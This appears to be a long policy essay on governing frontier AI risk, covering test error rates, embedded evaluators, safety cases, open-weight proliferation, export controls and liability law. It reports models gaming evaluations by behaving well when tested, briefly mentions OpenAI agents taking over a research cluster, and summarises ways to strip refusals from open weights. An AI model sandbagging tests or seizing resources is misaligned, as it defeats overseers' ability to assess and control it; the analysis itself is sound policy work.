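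Evaluation awareness makes passing a test weaker evidence that a model is safe. If dangerous models recognise the test and half of those it would have caught behave well enough to pass, it catches 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80. Of the models that pass, 3.4 percent are then dangerous, nearly three times the previous share. If the test caught only 10 percent of dangerous models, the same share as it flags among safe ones, its result would give no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

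Evaluators can reduce false alarms by testing flagged models again. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about ten of the 95 safe ones, so roughly three in four of the remaining alarms would be real. But it would also miss eight more dangerous models. In practice, if one test misclassifies a model, a similar test probably would too, so repeating tests helps less than these figures suggest.

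The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the tests' real error rates. Doctors can check a cancer test against thousands of patients whose condition later became clear, but there are few frontier models, and none has yet caused a catastrophe that would show which tests should have caught it. Researchers can roughly estimate how often a test misses faults by hiding one in a model and seeing whether evaluators find it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

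### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They get access to the models first and know how they trained them, but a bad result costs them money.

Britain's AISI appears in the evidence on frontier models more often than any other outside government tester. It has evaluated more than 30 of these models since November 2023. Before its first public trends report, it shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies. In 2026 it agreed to work with Australia and Germany. AISI is a research organisation, so it can warn a company about a model but can't forbid its release.

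After the summer's incidents, companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluation company Apollo Research argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), partly because a test of the finished model would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident. It also pointed out that risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that outsiders can't test these by sending prompts.

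In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can remove certain kinds of information from them. By contrast, an earlier review of the company's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review's publication but did not use it. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

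METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating shows what outside evaluators can and cannot establish with the new access. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a fair concern, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

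OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

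These arrangements are voluntary, and they put a handful of people inside companies that run thousands of agents at a time. METR works at both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect the outside checks on two leading developers at once.

### Who should have to prove what

Any weakness in the tests favours release if a government has to prove that a model is dangerous before blocking it, but favours delay if the developer has to prove that the model is safe. Supporters of putting the burden on the developer point out that it has the evidence, profits from the release and can pay for more tests, while the people at risk have none of these advantages. Aircraft makers and drug companies already have to show that their products meet a standard before selling them.

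The closest AI companies come to such a proof is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company has not noticed. If that claim is wrong, the company thinks its protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and more evaluation awareness than it has detected.

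This is far more informative than a list of test scores, because a critic can attack each claim separately. It is still not a proof. "Very unlikely" could mean a risk of one in 20 or one in 1,000, a 50-fold difference.

Opponents reply that no developer could meet a strict burden of proof. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. A programmer can prove that software never divides by zero because that fault has an exact definition, but nobody has exactly defined "will not help anyone make a weapon" or found a way to check that a model with billions of weights meets such a definition. A law that demanded such a proof today would amount to a ban on new frontier models, and its supporters should have to defend it as a ban.

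Regulators in aviation and medicine don't demand certainty. They decide how much evidence is enough, and the manufacturer has to supply it. An outside reviewer can already apply a similar test to AI by asking whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, without having to show that the model is dangerous. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument, in the February 2026 edition, that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR could only publish this finding, but it could have been enough to delay a release under a rule that put the burden of proof on developers.

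## How dangerous models spread, and what can slow it

Stopping one company's model does little good if people can soon get the same abilities elsewhere. That can happen if a developer publishes a model's weights, someone steals them, a rival distils the model by training its own on the original's answers, or another developer builds an equally capable model from scratch.

### Published weights

Of the ways a model can spread, publishing its weights gives the most complete copy to the most people. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters (roughly, weights), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be downloaded over a fast home connection in under an hour. Z.ai has no list of who has copies and cannot delete them.

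According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, filter requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. All of these depend on the model running on the developer's own computers. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can show the model harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and adjust the weights until it complies. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a shortcut. Refusal in 13 open-weight models depended on a single pattern of internal activity, and deleting that pattern stopped most refusals while leaving the models' other abilities largely intact.

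Attackers may not need either method. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI simply asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result fits the other two.

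### Stolen weights and copied answers

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets everything that publication would have given them, and stealing weights does not always require hacking. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret. Fewer people could then misuse the model, but the government's targets would not know to prepare.

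Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't require stealing the original model. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for under $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, sounded much like the OpenAI model. Other researchers soon found that models trained this way copied the original's style better than its abilities. Step-by-step solutions turned out to be better training material than short answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 samples, most of them step-by-step solutions from its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics.

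A company can try to stop others from distilling its model by hiding the model's full reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but distillers spread their questions across many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which would not look odd for a busy programmer. A model open only to a few vetted customers is much harder to distil, though it earns its developer less.

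### When training gets cheaper

Secrecy and account checks can't stop a developer who works independently. Cost can, for a while. But researchers keep finding training methods that need less compute, and chips do more calculations per dollar each year. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, then

cost after *t* years = cost today ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

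If the cost of a capability falls by two-thirds each year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $111 million in two years and $12 million in four.

The compute and money needed to train a model to a given level of performance are falling, but the rate is uncertain. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute a language model needs for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a plausible range of 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold. The paper also cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the cost of training to a given level will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

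| Yearly fall in cost | $1 billion capability after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | $277 million | $77 million |
| 2.7-fold | $137 million | $19 million |
| 3-fold | $111 million | $12 million |
| 4-fold | $63 million | $4 million |
| 4.8-fold | $43 million | $2 million |

The 2.7-fold rate is the best supported of these, but it leaves out cheaper chips and dates from before AI models did much of the research. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that the current rate may be higher. Threefold is therefore a reasonable round number, though it may be low.

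These sums cover compute, but a newcomer also needs data and skilled staff. It can skip many of the experiments that failed for the first developer. By the time it catches up to that developer's original model, the leading companies will have much stronger ones. Those stronger models may help defenders, but the older capability will be just as useful for building a weapon.

Legal triggers based on training compute also become less effective as equivalent models take less compute to train. At the 2.7-fold rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four years, well under the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Kembery adds that smaller training runs are easier to hide, but cautions that progress in shrinking models could stall.

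### How long the lead lasts

Rivals with large budgets don't wait for costs to fall, so the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, not years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking each open-weight model's score on an index of test results and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

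The gap between open-weight models and the frontier is not clearly closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index since January 2026.

Open-weight models are estimated to lag somewhat further behind closed models in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a shorter lag in hacking than overall. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on hacking and one from the previous December overall.

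The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

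Averages are also a poor guide to any particular capability. When AISI published its July estimate, it warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. By the end of August, one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had roughly matched it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in one set of tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

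Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Claude.

### Guarding the weights

Securing a model's weights protects only against theft. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and described five levels of protection. They concluded that companies would need several more years of heavy investment to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

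Developers can make a large model slower to steal by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. If those computers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 140 days to copy the whole model and has to go unnoticed throughout. Answers to customers are mostly text, which takes up little space, so the limit need not hurt the business much.

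The limit doesn't stop an insider who can walk out with a drive. Stricter rules on who may access the weights would help, but they would also slow down the company's own researchers. Companies now also have to guard against their own models, as OpenAI learned when its agents took over one of its research clusters.

Even perfect security contains a capability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. That delay is still valuable if the protected model is months ahead of any public model.

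### Choosing who gets the model

A developer can also let a few organisations use a dangerous model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose dozens of members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Fasano and colleagues report that the members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

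Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. This lets a hospital's security team test its own systems without setting off filters, while the public still gets most of the model's benefits.

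Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, someone who jailbreaks Fable gets much of what Mythos offers. Vetting can also fail. If 200 organisations have access and each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting in an outsider, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87 percent. But the developer can close the account once it notices, so this is much less serious than a leak of the weights.

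One company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors. Glasswing left out OpenAI, which the Council on Foreign Relations described as reportedly about six months behind. Yet AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, both in April. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. Big software makers were a sensible choice, but a water utility with unusual equipment had to hope that someone else would examine that equipment.

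### Keeping weights private

Withholding the weights of a dangerous model is the surest way to keep its safeguards in place. It does much less to stop the capability from spreading, because a single other developer can publish a comparable model. At least seven Chinese developers make highly capable models and release the weights, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). If each independently had a 90 percent chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that at least one developer would release such a model would still be 52 percent.

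Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing the weights under a licence with almost no conditions. That delay is long enough to find out what a model can do, but too short for defenders to do much about it. Z.ai was also among the companies that promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not adequately mitigate. Since each company sets its own risk thresholds, nobody outside Z.ai can say whether it broke that promise.

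Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban would not have bound Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, and would have left American researchers and companies relying even more on Chinese models. Mozilla, which favours open models, says a broad ban would endanger projects such as a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves without a signal. These are good reasons not to ban all open-weight models, but they are not reasons to reject a rule confined to models that can break into company networks, since neither project needs such a model.

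There is little public evidence so far that published weights have caused serious harm. Blanco relays an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that the case for a ban was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. The argument has some force, but attackers rarely say which tools they used, and Z.ai receives no record of what people do with their copies. Later that month, after critical flaws in PHP and other software became public in quick succession, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that AI's risks to cybersecurity had started to materialise.

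### Taking dangerous material out of the training data

If safeguards can be removed so easily, a developer might do better to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing that its model was getting steadily better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

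Moonshot then compared the published model with an unfiltered version, trained without the removal. Each model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual defences switched on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the published one 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 85.7 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

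The removal doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Writing a program that exploits a flaw takes programming skill, and someone who understands an operating system well enough to repair it knows much of what is needed to attack it. Moonshot could probably have reduced the score further only by making the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

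Biology may suit this method better, since a model can be very useful without knowing much about dangerous viruses. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered such material out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information given to them in the prompt, so a model with a search engine might recover some of what was filtered out. These were small models, and a frontier model might work out more of the missing knowledge for itself.

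Moonshot defended publishing K3.1 Pro, which still scored 81 percent. It said it did not want to push the limit of hacking ability with open weights, and that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under such a rule, the permitted level of danger rises with every closed release. The comparison also overlooks safeguards, because a closed model with filters and account checks may be less useful to a criminal than a weaker open model without them.

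### Controls on chips and on models

Unlike weights, chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to the uranium needed for nuclear weapons. They want governments to track high-end chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building features into the chips that reveal their location.

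The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has repeatedly changed which chips the restrictions cover. They make frontier training in China slower and more expensive but haven't prevented it. The White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports, and by autumn Moonshot had a model about two months behind the frontier.

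Better training methods also erode chip controls. If they keep cutting the computation needed 2.7-fold a year, then in four years a country whose chip supply never grew could train a model that would take about 50 times as many chips today, provided it kept up with the research. Chip controls also do little about weights already published. GLM-5.3 would fit in the memory of a single server with eight AI chips. Someone with one server could run far fewer copies than a large company, which would limit attacks on thousands of targets at once but not the design of a single pathogen.

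A government can also control exports of the models themselves by listing them as technology that needs a licence to be sent abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued such a rule for the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of it took effect. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5.

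China published its own draft in October 2026. According to a Reuters report relayed in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malicious software, and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. The stated concern is that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

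Export controls cannot recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are already public. But Chinese officials could block future releases if publishing a model's weights counts as exporting a controlled technology. That would give them more control over the world's supply of open-weight models than any American law could provide, though it is unclear whether they would use it to prevent misuse abroad.

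### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control something that anyone can copy. In the early 1990s, it classified strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only software with weak keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995, a French researcher used borrowed computer time to break a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days.

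People abroad got strong encryption despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread to other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed PGP's source code as books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned them back into working software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US. The US government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

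The export controls on encryption mainly affected law-abiding people. Most people use whatever encryption their browser provides, so for years many foreigners had weak encryption, while anyone with a serious reason to hide could install PGP. The weak export modes also remained in some software after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some modern browsers to use them.

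A ban on downloading published weights would probably work no better than the restrictions on PGP, the encryption software, did. A ban on publishing weights would also raise the question of whether code is protected speech, which the encryption cases never settled. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was protected, but the ruling never became final.

Restrictions on unpublished models have a better chance of working than restrictions on encryption did, at least until the cost of training falls. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from mathematics already published in journals, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. There was also less reason to restrict encryption, which mostly protects the people who use it.

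### Non-proliferation or adaptation

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that governments can keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states for as long as it matters, and they base their approach on efforts to contain nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They would combine control of chips with security for model weights and safeguards against misuse, which they compare to the checks DNA suppliers make before filling an order. They don't expect these measures to restrain the great powers, which they think would deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. But they argue that even rivals share an interest in keeping these capabilities from terrorists.

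Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who once sat on OpenAI's board, disagreed in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She objects that a given AI capability becomes several times cheaper to build every year, while uranium enrichment doesn't get easier at that rate. A government that wanted to keep the capability from everyone dangerous would first have to watch a few large companies, then hundreds of small ones, and eventually anybody with a decent computer. She thinks this would fail and would require an alarming amount of surveillance. Societies do get an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, which she argues they should use to prepare.

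By the summer of 2026, some people thought the buffer for hacking had already run out. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users. GLM-5.2 had just come out, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that it caused a stir by matching one of Anthropic's models on agentic tasks.

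Events have mostly supported Toner's view on hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about as tightly as any company has restricted a model, yet a comparable open-weight model existed within five months. The restriction delayed the spread of the capability but did not prevent it. The delay was still worthwhile, because defenders found thousands of flaws in the meantime.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case on biology, where a few months of preparation achieve much less and one successful attack could kill millions of people. Delay is more valuable there and may be easier to achieve, because developers can filter out dangerous biology without making a model much less useful. If the leading Chinese and American developers all did so, the buffer might last for years. Toner's point about cost applies to biology too, so the buffer would still end, but governments could do a lot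 in that time.

### What to do with the time

Repairing a software flaw protects people only once the repair reaches their machines. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an AI model could exploit this delay in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before it sends out the update containing it. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could read victims' files and steal their passwords just by getting them to open a web page.

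Mozilla can close this gap by keeping a fix private until the update is ready, or by sending updates out faster. Both cost far less than restricting a model and work against every attacker, whatever tool they use. A hospital or water company with machines that nobody can update has a harder job, because it has to replace them, disconnect them from the internet or practise working without them. An open-weight model catches up in six or seven months, which is shorter than an annual budget cycle, so many such organisations will not have started spending by then.

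Governments could use more of the buffer by testing open-weight models sooner. Defenders need test results before a model is released, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. Z.ai's two weeks of testing with partners could have provided those results in time if the partners had included the governments whose hospitals and power grids were at risk.

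Biological defences take longer to build than any lag researchers have measured between closed models and similar downloadable ones. Even in an emergency, a new vaccine needs most of a year of trials, and mask stockpiles, cleaner indoor air and universal screening of DNA orders take years to put in place. A country would therefore have to start before a closed model with a dangerous biological ability exists. If it waited until a closed model showed that ability, it would have perhaps three or four months, at the current overall lag, before anyone could download something similar.

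## Acting before harm or waiting for evidence

People who want governments to restrict a model before it has hurt anyone rely on four premises:

1. The model could help to cause a catastrophe.
2. The prospect of paying for the damage afterwards won't make its developer careful enough.
3. Waiting for better evidence would risk more than it would teach.
4. The restriction would prevent enough harm to be worth its cost.

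Tests and incidents are mainly evidence about whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The rest of the argument depends on law and economics, and much of it predates AI.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Lawsuits compensate victims, and the threat of being sued can also prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for every injury it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it would prevent, without an official telling it which ones to take. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that determine whether this works better than regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

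A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the problem in mathematical form. Ideally, a company would choose its precautions to minimise

cost of precautions + (chance of an accident × harm)

But a company that worries only about lawsuits will minimise

cost of precautions + (chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

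Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the developer has $100 billion, and victims have an even chance of suing successfully. The developer then treats the disaster as a $50 billion loss, a twentieth of its true size. If a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save society $1 billion on average but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

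Regulation's weakness is that regulators usually know less than the companies do. If they can't tell which companies pose the most danger, they have to set one standard for all, and the most dangerous companies then do too little. Shavell concluded that using both methods is usually best, with regulation setting a minimum and liability pushing the riskier companies beyond it. But liability adds nothing when companies have so little to fear from lawsuits that none would do more than the rule requires.

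AI developers know more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. But a government may know things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to obtain a pathogen.

Liability would work about as badly as it could after a terrorist attack carried out with a model's help. The attackers would not care about being sued and could not pay. Their victims would have to sue the developer, and would first need to know who carried out the attack and what help the attackers had. The FBI took nearly seven years to name the man it believed had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. If the attackers had used a closed model, the developer might have a record of their conversations, but with an open-weight model there would probably be no record. A court might also decide that the attackers' crime, rather than the model, was the legal cause of the deaths.

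Nuclear law offers a partial answer to that last difficulty. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators who fail to provide adequate security remain liable for harm that other people cause, and suggest the same rule for AI companies.

### A bill to make developers pay

The most ambitious attempt to make liability work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures published in July. It would impose strict liability, meaning that victims would not have to show that the developer was careless. American courts already apply this rule to a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

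The bill would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries could come from a single event or add up over 12 months. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would therefore cover a model that caused deaths one at a time.

Several provisions block ways a developer might avoid paying. It could not argue that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to make its customers pay. Every frontier developer that had contributed to the model, including any whose models others had distilled, would be liable for the whole loss, so victims could collect from whichever had money. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or an altered copy.

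Victims would therefore have an easier case and more companies to collect from. But the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or show that they could pay. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of harm "on a magnitude no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If no insurer could absorb such a loss, most developers couldn't either. Victims would also struggle to collect damages awarded by a state court from a Chinese developer with few assets in America.

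Strict liability may even be the wrong kind of liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a company no reason to make a disaster smaller once the disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company. For a company with less than $1 trillion, a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has the same expected cost as a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it has a reason to be careful even when a disaster would bankrupt it.

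Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has $5 billion, could cause a $200 billion disaster and is choosing between safety programmes. The last two columns of this table follow from those figures, assuming that victims always sue and win.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected total cost to society | Expected total cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
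| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company does best with the basic one. A negligence rule helps a little. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing more, which is less than the $60 million the basic one would cost it. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, so the stricter standard would lead to less care. A regulator could require the comprehensive programme directly.

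The leading developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so they have more to lose. But much of their value is expected future profit, which could vanish just when victims sought compensation.

Ramakrishnan also describes two ways liability can make matters worse. A company may avoid investigating its models' dangers, because plaintiffs could use what it found to show that it knew about them. And a company that already faces a ruinous claim may take bigger risks, since only a huge profit could save it.

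Gabriel Weil, the law professor who gave the examples of dynamite and tigers, has tried to fix the problems with liability. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which introduces a talk by Weil, describes a plan to supplement strict liability. Developers would need more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities grew. Courts would also award punitive damages, beyond the victims' losses, to deal with risks too large to insure. A company would then pay extra for a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, while it still had the money.

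Punitive damages work only if a smaller accident comes first. Compulsory insurance doesn't depend on an earlier accident, but requiring a company to buy it before releasing a model is already a restriction before harm. If no insurer would sell the policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. American nuclear operators have long had to carry insurance, and their liability is capped, though Kierans and colleagues note that the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. In addition to requiring insurance, the government licenses every reactor.

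Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm, provided they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Liability already gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, and the bill would weaken that incentive further, so it makes sense only alongside rules that apply before harm occurs.

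### Choices that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs and found that in important cases the uncertainty itself justifies some restriction. Developers who leave a canyon alone can still flood it next year, but nobody can restore a flooded canyon if it turns out to have been valuable. The value of keeping that choice open is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

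Publishing a model's weights is a commitment of this kind. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing now would bring $1 billion of benefits in the first year. After that, there is a 90 percent chance that the model proves safe and brings another $20 billion, and a 10 percent chance that it proves dangerous and does $100 billion of damage.

| Choice | Expected value if a year of study would settle the question | Expected value if a year would teach nothing |
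|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $18 billion | $8 billion |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, which would be enough to justify it in an ordinary calculation. But if a year of study would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth twice as much, because the developer gives up $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. If the year would teach the developer nothing, the delay loses $1 billion with no benefit. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) states explicitly that an option to postpone has value only if the person who waits learns something.

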